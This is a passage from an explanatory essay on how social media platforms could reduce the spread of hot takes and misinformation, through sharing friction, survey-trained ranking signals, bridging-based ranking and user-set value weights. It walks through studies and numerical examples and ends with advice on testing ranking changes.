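Adding the same friction to every post therefore reduces shares of the faster-spreading post by a larger proportion. The hot take still gets seven times as many shares as the reasoned post, down from nine times. Both posts reach fewer readers, without anyone having thought more carefully about them.

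Models of real networks also suggest that limits can help. Garland and colleagues describe a study that used data from public WhatsApp groups in an epidemic model. The study found that smaller groups and forwarding limits can slow the spread of misinformation. In another model, limiting how many times people could pass on a message, or to how many others, improved the ratio of true to false messages. That model assumes that messages get distorted each time someone passes them on, which is more likely when people retell a rumour than when they reshare a post unchanged.

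### Facebook's test of three measures

Facebook planned a direct comparison of ways to slow resharing. In a leaked internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a team working on societal violence proposed to test three measures for use in crises:

- **Reshare speed limit.** Facebook would slow down content that was moving quickly down a chain of reshares. The post claims "proven effects on misinformation and viral inflammatory content".
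- **Reshare depth demotion.** Facebook would show people fewer reshares that were two or more steps from the original post. The post claims proven effects on misinformation and inflammatory content.
- **Removal of predicted downstream sharing.** Facebook's ranking raised a post's score if it expected people further down the chain to share or comment on it. The team would remove this prediction from the score for all posts. The post claims proven effects on misinformation only.

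The speed limit acts most directly on the lag in the loop. A hot take that collects shares within minutes would trigger it, giving a slower post time to catch up, as in the earlier timing example. Depth demotion limits how far a post can spread, however long it takes. Removing predicted downstream sharing adds no delay, but it means that the predicted reactions of Ana's friends' friends can no longer push a post up her feed.

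The team planned to run the test for a month in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. Each measure would apply to 1% of users, with another 1% as a control group. Facebook's fact-checking and detection software covered these countries poorly, so the team preferred measures that don't depend on what a post says.

The word "proven" is based on internal studies that the post links to but does not describe. In the comments, one employee pointed out that the data on reshare depth came only from the United States. Another replied that Facebook had already used depth demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content, and that the new experiment would provide more robust data. The post gives no results. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues index the leaked papers. They list a related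 "Max Reshare Depth Experiment", but no title that suggests the results of this test.

Two of the measures have a little more evidence behind them. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in early tests on posts about civic and health topics, giving less weight to predicted downstream sharing helped limit false content. Facebook made that change for those topics in spring 2020, but its chief executive resisted applying it more widely if it would reduce engagement.

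Facebook's own figures suggest how much depth demotion could achieve. Social Media Today quotes a newsletter's account of internal research, which found that 38% of views of misinformation in link posts, and 65% of views of misinformation in photos, came after two reshares. About 20% of views of content from Facebook Pages, the accounts used by brands and public figures, came at a depth of two or more. If a demotion halved all these deep views and nothing else changed, views of misinformation would fall by 19% for links and about 33% for photos, and views of Page content would fall by about 10%.

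Depth demotion could still favour the wrong posts. The traffic post's author has few followers and depends on friends of friends to pass it on, while a celebrity's one-liner can reach millions without being reshared. People can also copy a post's text and publish it as their own, which resets the depth to zero.

Whether a speed limit or depth demotion works better depends on how the unwanted posts spread. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) focused on 12.1 million of the posts that Americans reshared around the 2020 election, each with at least 100 reshares. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of them false. The false posts spread more slowly than the others and through longer chains, which would make depth demotion the better tool against them.

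Facebook's penalties may have caused this pattern. They applied to Pages and Groups that repeatedly shared misinformation but not to ordinary users, so false posts may have spread through users instead. Hot takes may also spread differently from false posts. An analyst should check how hot takes and reasoned posts each spread on a given platform before choosing between the two measures.

### Pausing posts that spread unusually fast

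Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly, to give investors time to absorb the news. Some researchers have proposed similar "virality circuit breakers" for social media, which would leave a fast-spreading post up but stop feeds from promoting it.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election, using 10.5 million tweets. In their model, a topic spreads faster when people with many followers post about it, and more slowly as time passes. They fitted the model to each burst, then reran it with different interventions.

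| Intervention, applied to every burst | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Removing everything after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Removing everything after 4 hours | 56% |
| Reducing virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45% |
| Prompts that reduce each person's sharing by 10% from the start | 26% |

After four hours, a mild slowdown achieved most of what complete removal did, because each prevented post also prevented later ones. Platforms could therefore act early on a post they only suspect is false, since mistakes would do less harm. The benefit was much smaller when the circuit breaker applied to only one burst in five, so catching most bursts matters more than slowing each one severely.

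In practice, a platform can't set virality to 90% of its previous value. It can stop recommending a post or hide the share button, but it would have to measure how much each change slows the spread. The model also covers only misinformation during periods of rapid growth.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues got better results by combining weak measures. One package slowed 5% of content after two hours, removed a fifth of that content after four hours, added prompts that reduced sharing by 10%, and banned some repeat offenders. It cut total posts by 53%.

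A pause can also give fact-checkers time to work. Garland and colleagues cite a study of Community Notes, the context that users add to misleading posts on X. The notes greatly reduced sharing of the posts they appeared on, but arrived too late to change those posts' overall reach much. Another simulation, in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, compares sharing friction with fact-check labels while varying how many hours pass before either begins. Any platform planning a circuit breaker should run the same comparison, using the delays its own reviewers usually need.

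Facebook used a measure it called a virality circuit breaker around the 2020 election. The company began a period of intense moderation on 9 October. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the average number of reshares before and during this period, including only posts with at least 100 reshares.

| | Before 9 October | 9 October to 10 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts rated false | 770 | 495 | −36% |
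| Political posts | 735 | 674 | −8% |
| All posts | 951 | 928 | −2% |

The average for false posts rose to 572 when Facebook relaxed its rules in December and fell to 534 when it tightened them again in January. This fits the idea that the measures worked, but Facebook introduced many of them at once, so no one outside the company can say what the circuit breaker contributed. The number of widely shared false posts had also been falling since July, before the emergency measures began. The academics in the team asked Meta for more details but did not receive them.

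### Hiding like counts

Public like counts let early reactions influence later ones, as the Music Lab experiment showed with download counts. In 2019 Instagram and Facebook began testing "Project Daisy", which hid a post's like count from everyone but its author. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab and Shorenstein Center, reproduces results from leaked internal documents.

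On Instagram, likes fell by 1.2% and comments by 2.1%. In Facebook's test in Australia, reshares fell by 1.7%, while the change in original posts was too small to distinguish from zero. The table shows younger Instagram users' average survey answers after seven weeks, with higher numbers meaning more.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
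| How much did you care about likes on your posts? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

People cared slightly less about likes but felt no better about their feeds. The discussion paper credits the project with improving teenagers' well-being, but that claim seems to rest mainly on the teenagers' opinion that hiding likes would make Instagram better.

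The small effects are unsurprising, because the design blocked only one of three ways likes affect a feed. Other readers could no longer see the count, but Instagram could still rank posts by likes, and authors could still learn from their own totals. The paper's results also don't show whether popularity became less concentrated, the most likely benefit judging by Music Lab.

Hiding counts can also remove a useful signal. One participant said they would normally scroll past a meme but might read it if it had 100,000 likes. A long post may need that kind of recommendation more than a one-liner does. Instagram eventually launched the feature in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on.

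Delaying the counts might work better than hiding them. A platform could show no likes for the first few hours, then show them to everyone, including the author. By then the slower approvals in the timing example would have arrived. Readers would still learn which posts other people liked, but a hot take's early lead would not sway them. Project Daisy did not test this, and the delay would make little difference unless the platform also waited to use the likes in ranking.

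### A simulation of friction and learning

Jahn and colleagues simulated 1,000 users to test whether friction improves what people share or only reduces how much they share. Each user sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. On their turn, users are equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from their feed.

The simulation gives every post a quality score and an engagement score, each between 0 and 1. It draws the two scores independently, and low scores are more common than high ones. Users choose what to reshare by engagement, so a post scoring 0.8 on engagement is four times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.2.

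Friction stops a reshare with probability f. Users who have encountered friction may learn from it. From then on, with probability ℓ each time they reshare, they choose by quality instead of engagement.

Suppose a feed contains only two posts. One has an engagement score of 0.8 and a quality of 0.2, and the other has the reverse. Here is what happens to 100 attempted reshares:

| | Engaging post | Better post |
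|---|---|---|
| No friction | 80 | 20 |
| Friction stops one in ten (f = 0.1), no learning | 72 | 18 |
| The same friction, users choose by quality half the time (ℓ = 0.5) | 45 | 45 |
| The same friction, users always choose by quality (ℓ = 1) | 18 | 72 |

Friction alone removes a tenth of each post's reshares and leaves the ratio at four to one. In the full simulation, it also reduced reshares without improving quality. With f at 0.1, average quality in people's feeds was about 0.33 without learning, about 0.41 when users applied what they had learned half the time, and about 0.47 when they always did.

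Raising friction above f = 0.1 did not help. At that level, users meet friction on average once in every ten attempts to reshare, so most of them soon have the chance to learn. Extra friction mostly stops people who would have chosen well.

Friction alone doesn't improve quality in the simulation because the simulation assumes that friction stops good and bad reshares equally often. Laura Jahn told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that the idea is to introduce a small pause so that people reflect before they share. If reflection made people abandon 30% of hot takes and only 5% of reasoned posts, the mix would improve even if they learned nothing. The simulation can't show whether real pauses have this effect. It also assumes that learning never fades, so it may overstate how well occasional prompts work.

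Jahn and colleagues propose a field experiment in which people about to like or share a post would sometimes have to answer a question about the platform's rules. The quiz would appear at random, not only when someone was about to break a rule. A public broadcaster in Norway has similarly tested readers' understanding of an article in its comment section. The later journal version, *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), still presents the experiment as a proposal. To address hot takes, the quiz would need to teach people to recognise posts that give reasons, since a hot take can comply with every platform rule.

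### The wider case for friction

Garland and colleagues argue that social media companies have treated efficiency as a goal in itself, although many systems work better with some friction. In one study, speed humps reduced by 53% to 60% the odds that a car would injure or kill a child. In a school of fish, false alarms rarely spread far because each fish responds to only a few neighbours, so the whole school flees only if many fish detect the threat. These comparisons make the idea plausible, but a platform can't use them to work out how much friction to add.

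One suggested way to describe any design is by whether users can see it, whether it depends on a post's content, and whether it gives users more or less control. A prompt to reconsider an unkind reply is visible, depends on content and leaves the choice to the user. A hidden limit on fast-spreading posts applies regardless of content and gives users less control. It is harder to ignore than a prompt, but users can't tell why their posts have stopped spreading.

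They interpret the evidence as showing that prompts aimed at individuals work less reliably at scale than changes to how content spreads, which can have dramatic effects. Their case for changing how content spreads relies heavily on simulations. One of their real-world examples is Facebook's policy of lowering the ranking of groups that repeatedly posted misinformation. Engagement per post fell by 16% to 31%, but the groups did not substantially change how often they linked to unreliable sites.

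One of two proposed lines of research would compare communities of different sizes on Reddit and Wikipedia, where users set many of their own rules, to see how much friction each size needs. The Portuguese-language Wikipedia, for example, has changed its restrictions on unregistered editors several times since 2008, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after each change.

Another study would follow a platform after an intervention to see whether it settles into a better state or returns to the old one. Researchers could show prompts to a random group of feed users for a month, remove them for half the group, and compare everyone's sharing a month later. If the improvement lasted without the prompts, people would have learned from them.

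### Objections to friction

**People may stop noticing prompts.** Garland and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people get used to warning labels, and caution that repeated messages can annoy users. A platform can test whether its prompts lose their effect by comparing how often people change their minds after a prompt in their first week and in their tenth. It should also show the prompt to some people for the first time in week ten, in case that week's news was less tempting to share. Showing prompts less often might hold people's attention longer.

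**Friction slows urgent news.** A warning about a gas leak can spread as fast as a hot take, and a speed limit that ignores content will delay both. Exempting the emergency services would help, but the first warning often comes from a neighbour. Facebook's team planned to track how its three measures affected "Essential Content" as well as harmful posts, and any test of a speed limit should include a similar check. The test should also run long enough to show long-term effects, because Garland and colleagues cite research in which slowing down news articles had different effects in the short and long term, for both credible and unreliable sources.

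**Friction may deter the wrong people.** Someone with a mild interest in a post may give up at the first prompt, while a committed campaigner clicks through. Suppose 95 casual users each share one post a week and five committed users each share 20. If a prompt stops 40% of the casual users' shares and 10% of the committed users' shares, the committed users' portion of all shares rises from 51% to 61%. A cap of ten shares a week per user would instead lower it to 34%.

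| | Casual users' shares | Committed users' shares | Committed users' part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| Prompt | 57 | 90 | 61% |
| Cap of ten a week | 95 | 50 | 34% |

The prompt and the cap reduce total sharing by about the same amount, but the prompt leaves the committed users with more influence over what spreads. It also gives the ranker less information about what casual users like. This matters on real platforms, since González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of Facebook users produced most of the content that fact-checkers rated false.

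Friction that increases with use mostly affects heavy users. Facebook stopped people from inviting large numbers of friends to a group at once, a limit that barely affects someone who invites two. Organised campaigners can evade a cap by running several accounts, so it works only if the platform can detect those accounts.

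## Changing the signals a feed learns from

A platform can change what the recommender learns from people's behaviour. Unlike friction, which acts on people before the platform records what they do, this leaves them as free to react as before and keeps the loop fast. It mainly addresses haste, but it can also make a feed less dependent on early reactions if the recommender learns to predict considered judgement as soon as a post appears.

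### Taking the points away from anger

The easiest change is to adjust the weight of a single signal. Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes because choosing an emoji takes an extra step, which it treated as a sign of stronger feeling. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* report on leaked documents, describes an employee asking whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

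Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Nieman Lab gives no figures, so activity may still have fallen slightly.

Setting one signal's weight to zero leaves the other signals in place. Suppose an enraging post has a 4% chance of getting an angry face, worth five points, and a 1% chance of getting a significant comment, worth thirty, for a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A well-loved post has a 4% chance of getting a heart, also worth five points, and a 0.3% chance of getting a significant comment, for a score of 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29. If the angry face is worth zero, the enraging post's score falls to 0.3, but it still ranks higher because it is more likely to get a comment.

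The change also targets anger rather than haste. The cheerful claim about the best album of the decade still collects hearts just as quickly. If a reader studies a report on corruption and then taps the angry face, that reaction no longer counts, even though it reflects considered judgement.

Facebook also tried cutting the final scores of posts it judged to be bad, but this sometimes failed outright. A few posts scored as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. Checking the highest scores before demoting posts by a fixed fraction can reveal whether the cut is large enough.

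### Predicting survey answers

A weight treats every angry face alike, whereas a survey can ask what someone thought of a particular post. Nobody will answer a question after every post, so the platform asks about a few and trains a model to predict the answer for the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works in Facebook's feed of short videos:

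1. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It gives some answers more weight than others, to correct for the people who don't respond.
3. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranker's existing predictions, such as how likely the user is to like the video.
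4. The small model scores each candidate video. A high score earns the video a modest boost and a low score moves it down.

The third step is why a small number of survey answers can be enough. The main ranker has already learned from everyone's reactions, so the small model only has to learn which combinations of predicted reactions tend to go with a "yes". In effect, the survey answers set the weights. The same step also limits the model. If a hot take and a reasoned post have the same predicted reactions and similar features, the model will give them similar scores, whatever people think of them on reflection.

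Meta compared the model with an older rule of thumb for identifying videos that match a user's interests. Of the matches the model identified, 63.2% were correct, compared with 48.3% for the rule, but more than a third were still wrong. The model also found 66.1% of the true matches, compared with 45.4% for the rule. In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

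These are good results for Meta, but a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still waste their time. People also answer while scrolling, so their answers may be nearly as hasty as likes.

The wording of the question matters a lot. *Retentive Relevance*, by another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared three questions about recommended videos, each put to its own sample of users in 18 countries. It tested whether the answers to each question helped a model predict which users would come back the next day.

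| Survey question added to the model | Responses | Accuracy of predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Of the three survey questions, only the one about returning significantly improved the prediction of retention. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking for a considered judgement, but it did not significantly improve the prediction. A platform that chose its survey question by how well it predicts return visits would therefore drop the one most relevant to the problem of hasty reactions. That choice would reflect a goal of retaining users, since the test did not measure what helps them.

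Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answer to the question about returning. With p as the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking works like this:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost to the video's usual score;
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p;
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

The gap between the thresholds keeps uncertain predictions from changing the ranking. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of content fell by about 1.4%, and uses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%. The team acknowledges that two weeks is too short to show lasting value to users.

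A survey can gather opinions without interrupting the feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes how Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launch, and how the dating app Hinge asks people about the quality of their dates. Hinge asks after the date, when the person has had a chance to form an opinion. A social feed could ask people about a post they read the day before. That could capture Ana's unrecorded approval of the traffic post.

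### Correcting for hasty clicks

Agan and colleagues propose using surveys to measure where clicks go wrong. The platform asks a small sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, and compares their answers with what they clicked. It then trains a model to predict the gap for each kind of post and user, and adds that gap to the ranking:

corrected score = predicted clicks + predicted gap between preference and clicks

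Suppose a survey produces these invented figures:

| Kind of post | Clicked | Wanted on reflection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-liners | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Long posts | 12% | 28% | +16 points |

The platform can now correct its predictions for posts that nobody has answered a survey about:

| Post | Predicted clicks | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-liner about the street | 35% | −10 | 25 |
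| Traffic post | 14% | +16 | 30 |
| An exceptionally popular one-liner | 45% | −10 | 35 |

The traffic post overtakes the one-liner about the street, but the most popular one-liner stays on top. The correction removes only the advantage that one-liners, as a group, get from hasty clicks.

The survey can be small because it estimates one gap per kind of post rather than one per post. With 400 answers about each kind, the figures for what people want would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The platform doesn't have to define hot takes in advance, since the model can find the relevant features. But the model needs answers about long posts, and a feed that rarely shows long posts will collect few of them, so it would help to show some long posts at random.

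The correction treats all posts of the same kind alike. When the traffic engineer points out in one line that a chart's axes are the wrong way round, her post loses ten points like every other one-line post. A model with better information about content could make finer distinctions, but it would need more answers.

Agan and colleagues also suggest a version for platforms that can't assume their surveys are free of bias. It compares a more automatic action with a less automatic one, such as pausing on a post and sharing it after reading to the end. If the two actions disagree about a kind of post, the platform continues the trend from the hastier signal through the slower one, towards what a fully considered signal would show. In simplified form, with b₁ and b₂ as the biases of the faster and slower signals:

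estimate = slower signal + b₂ / (b₁ − b₂) × (slower signal − faster signal)

Suppose that, on a common scale, long posts score 10 on the faster signal and 16 on the slower one. If the signals' biases are 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, the estimate is 18. If the slower signal's bias is 0.3 instead, the estimate is 34. The researchers' questions about how automatic an action is can rank the signals, but they don't provide the bias values. A platform would probably need some trustworthy survey answers to set them, which removes much of the method's appeal.

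Neither version has been tested. The researchers offer both as illustrations of how psychology could inform an algorithm, and their experiments on hurried choices measured the problem without testing a solution.

### Rewarding people's return

A platform might avoid surveys by tracking whether people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a session can draw someone back through quick gratification, which has a strong effect that soon fades, or through lasting value, which has a weaker effect that persists.

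They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same mathematics for earthquakes. With the rates of fading from the paper's main simulations, the model is:

rate of visits = base rate + sum over past visits of (g × 4e^(−4s) + v × e^(−s))

Here s is the time since a past visit, g is the quick gratification it gave and v is its lasting value. The table compares two invented sessions, with time in days.

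| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a gratifying session (g = 0.4, v = 0.1) | Extra visits per day after a valuable session (g = 0.1, v = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly causes half an extra visit in total, so a platform cannot tell the sessions apart by counting visits alone, but it can by looking at when the visits happen. Once the platform has estimated g and v for different kinds of content, it can rank by v alone.

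Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will identify both quantities, provided they fade at different rates. They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same model. The method recovered the simulated user's tastes well when gratification faded four times as fast as value, and badly when the two faded equally fast. Ranking by the recovered value gave the simulated user the most benefit the set-up allowed. Ranking by engagement gave her little more than half as much, even when gratification and value conflicted only slightly.

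The method would be much harder to use on a real feed. In the test that varied the rates of fading, it learned from about a million sessions by one user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many, so the researchers suggest pooling data from people with similar behaviour. Their proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but the feedback loop breaks that assumption in any feed that learns from recent visits.

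Return visits can also be an imperfect guide, because people may keep returning to something that does them no good. The model leaves out long-term addiction, in which visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. In *Ranking by Engagement*, published by the Integrity Institute, Cunningham observes that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than people with chronological ones, so a platform that judged rankings only by whether people return would still have chosen engagement-based ranking.

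Companies have nonetheless deployed other long-term rewards. Bakhshi and colleagues cite a 2023 system for Kuaishou, a short-video service with an audience on the scale of a billion. The system uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to try to improve retention by shortening the time until each user's next visit. Spotify has used a podcast recommender that values a suggestion by the listening it leads to over the following months.

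Podcasts suit this approach because a listener who likes a show comes back for the next episode. There is no next episode for a post about a street closure, and if Ana sees 200 posts in one visit and returns the next morning, the platform can't easily tell which of them brought her back. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging everything in a session, but a single good post among 200 would barely change that average.

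Another way to bring in longer-term goals is to give the recommender a second module that works against the first. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a feed with one module rewarded when users accepted recommendations and the other when they avoided long sessions. When the modules learned separately, addiction-like behaviour fell, but many simulated users eventually left the platform. Letting each module learn from the other's feedback kept more of them in a balanced pattern of use.

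They also varied how fast the engagement module adapted, which few studies of feeds have done. Behaviour was more stable when it adapted slowly, because the other module then had time to discourage long sessions. This gives some support to the idea that speed itself matters. However, the users were simulated, and the experiment changed how much the module learned from each reaction rather than how long it waited before using one.

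### Looking for approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, which uses the idea to decide which users' notes to show. Its core formula predicts how someone will rate a note:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's side × note's side)

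The software infers each rater's side from past ratings, without asking about politics. If the people who like a note are mostly on one side, the software attributes their approval to their shared side and gives the note little credit for it. X shows a note only if it has a high score for general appeal.

Suppose that 80 left-leaning people and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning approval | Right-leaning approval | Average of all ratings | Average of the two sides |
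|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple count favours Note A because more of its supporters took part. The last column, a rough proxy for general appeal, favours Note B.

Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* reports that a group including academics and staff from LinkedIn and Pinterest concluded that engagement from a diverse set of users is a useful sign of quality. Ranking posts by this signal, known as bridging, would probably make insults aimed at one side less rewarding to post, but would do less to discourage haste. People of every political persuasion can approve of a hot take about an album within seconds, while a careful argument for closing the street may persuade only those already sympathetic. The relevant divide may also be between drivers and cyclists, which software trained on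 national politics won't detect.

Bridging adds a delay because the platform has to wait for ratings from both sides. Community Notes tend to arrive too late to change a post's overall reach much. A feed could predict cross-party approval instead of waiting for it, as one of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did, but the prediction's accuracy would be limited by how well the model represents each side's views.

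### Letting users set the goal

All these designs leave the platform to decide what counts as a good post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a way to let users decide. The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each of 19 values, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The new ranking sorts posts by:

score = sum over all values of (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

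The researchers first tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. They took posts from the X feeds of 141 people and showed each person two unlabelled versions, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked version 76.1% of the time. Over a third were right in all four rounds, compared with the roughly 6% expected from guessing.

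In another experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves using sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Within the second group, the number of sliders moved made little difference. A designer could reasonably start with one or two values and let keen users add others.

People may recognise a feed without wanting to read it, and neither experiment followed people who used such a feed day after day. The method also reorders only what X has already selected, in this case a few hundred posts from the "For You" feed, so the sliders can't bring back the traffic post if X's model never selects it.

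Posts that express a value strongly score higher, whether or not they argue for it well. If Ana gives protecting nature a weight of 1, a post reading "Cars are poison, ban them all" might score 6, while the traffic post, which weighs cleaner air against lost trade, might score 3. Ranking by values could therefore favour hot takes, unless the platform also rates how well posts give reasons.

Sliders also depend on people knowing what they want and remembering to say so. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that prompts people to work out what they want as they watch YouTube Shorts. A user can ask to see more of something or to avoid it. If she watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding video games to her "avoid" list. It also prompts her to say whether a video fits one of her preferences when that is unclear.

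If fewer than 6% of the videos she has seen in the past 48 hours match something she wants more of, Compass searches for matching videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats these as her own actions. If that doesn't change the feed fast enough, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It also removes videos she wants to avoid.

The researchers gave Compass to eight people. Another seven got a version with the same settings but no prompts. It steered the feed when they created a preference, and after that only when they pressed a button. Each person used their system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

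| | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what the user wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of background steering, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

People using Compass also felt more in control, and their feeds were about as diverse as the others. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences could easily be due to chance in such a small study. Most participants were young adults whom the researchers reached through personal connections.

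The study can't show how much reflection contributed to the better match between feeds and preferences. Compass feeds matched people's preferences well from the start instead of improving session by session, and Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the automatic steering. A third group with steering but no prompts would separate the effects of steering and reflection. The prompts did keep people adjusting their preferences, which the manual version almost completely failed to do.

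If many people used simulated likes, YouTube would be training its model on reactions nobody had, and creators would see approval from people who never watched their videos. A platform could avoid this by letting users tell it their preferences directly.

### Who answers, who cheats and who never opens the settings

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users whether one-liners are worth their time, and gets 100 answers from the heavy users and 20 from the light ones. If 60% of heavy users and 30% of light users say yes, the raw result is 55%, although the true figure for everyone asked is 45%. Counting each light user's answer five times corrects the result to 45%. Bakhshi and colleagues use a more elaborate version that accounts for age, region and past activity. This kind of weighting doesn't help if the people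 who answer differ from similar people who don't, for instance because only annoyed people respond.

Random surveys are harder to rig than likes because users can't choose to be surveyed. Suppose 20,000 real people see a post and 2% like it, while a campaign likes it from 1,000 fake accounts. The fake accounts supply 1,000 of the 1,400 likes, or 71%. If the platform instead surveys 1% of viewers and everyone answers, it gets 200 real answers and 10 fake ones. But if only 5% of the real people respond and all the fake accounts do, half of the answers are fake. A platform that relies on surveys therefore has to monitor response rates as well as results.

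Other designs have weaknesses too. Raters who want to sway Community Notes could pose as the other side by voting against their own views for a while. Authors could fill their posts with phrases that a language model classifies as compassionate or respectful. Authors will also adapt to whatever the new ranking rewards, as publishers did when Facebook gave points for comments, so a signal that predicts considered judgement at launch may predict it less well a year later. A platform can check for this by continuing to survey a random sample and comparing the answers with the model's predictions.

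Giving people what they ask for may also narrow what they see, as it did in Milli and colleagues' small trial. Compass didn't make feeds less diverse, but the researchers measured the variety of videos, not of political views. A user could ask for cookery, guitars and a single opinion about the street closure, and the feed would still count as varied. Combining stated preferences with bridging would counter this narrowing, but it would sometimes overrule the user.

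A more basic weakness of controls is that few people use them. In ten days, the seven people with the manual version of Compass changed an existing preference only once between them, and one forgot the system was there. Barua and colleagues also note that on platforms where anyone can build a custom feed, only a small fraction of users ever do. A ranking trained on survey answers applies to everyone by default, including people who never answer a question, so it will usually change more of what users see than even a well-designed settings page.

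## Judging whether a change works and who can require it

A platform should test a new default ranking on some users before applying it to everyone, because it could harm all of them. Counting clicks for a week would be the easiest test, but it would favour quick reactions over considered judgement, which is the fault the test is meant to detect.

### How a one-week test can pick the wrong feed

In an invented example, a platform gives 10,000 people a redesigned feed with fewer hot takes and leaves another 10,000 on the old feed. People on the old feed click 100 times a week, and 2% of them leave the platform each week. People on the redesigned feed click 94 times a week, and 1% leave.

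| Week | Clicks on the old feed | Clicks on the redesigned feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 940,000 | −6% |
| 4 | 941,000 | 912,000 | −3% |
| 8 | 868,000 | 876,000 | +1% |
| 26 | 603,000 | 731,000 | +21% |

After one week, the team would see 6% fewer clicks and scrap the redesign. If it had waited, the redesigned feed would have overtaken the old one in weekly clicks in week 8 and in total clicks since the start in week 14.

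The short test makes both mistakes a feed can make. It relies on clicks, which are hasty signals, and it ends before people's slower decisions to stay or leave affect the number of clicks. Counting departures instead would have helped even without a longer test. By the end of the first week, 200 people have left the old feed and 100 have left the new one, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Differences in departures between real feeds are likely to be much smaller, so most tests need both a better outcome measure and more time.

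### Designing the test

Before the test starts, the team should choose a main outcome that the new ranking is not trained to raise. If the ranking learns from answers to "Was this worth your time?", asking the same question right after each post will make the ranking look better than it is. The team could ask people the next day about a post they saw, or measure the share of all views that go to hot takes. It should still record engagement, in case the change reduces it.

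The team should also fix the test's end date in advance. If a redesign has no effect, but the team checks the results every week for ten weeks and stops as soon as they look statistically significant, it will report a false effect about 19% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check at the usual threshold. The test also has to last long enough for the model to retrain and for authors to notice what the new ranking promotes.

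After launch, the platform can keep a small group of users on the old feed for a year or more. Comparing them with other users shows the combined effect of many small changes. If 20 changes each raised clicks by 0.5% in a short test, the total gain should be about 10%. A gain of only 3% over the group on the old feed would mean that some of the early gains had faded or overlapped.

The group that stays on the old feed needs its own model, or the old feed will start learning from people who use the new one. But a model trained on 1% of users may perform worse just because it has less data, so the fair comparison is with another 1% who get the new feed from a model trained only on them.

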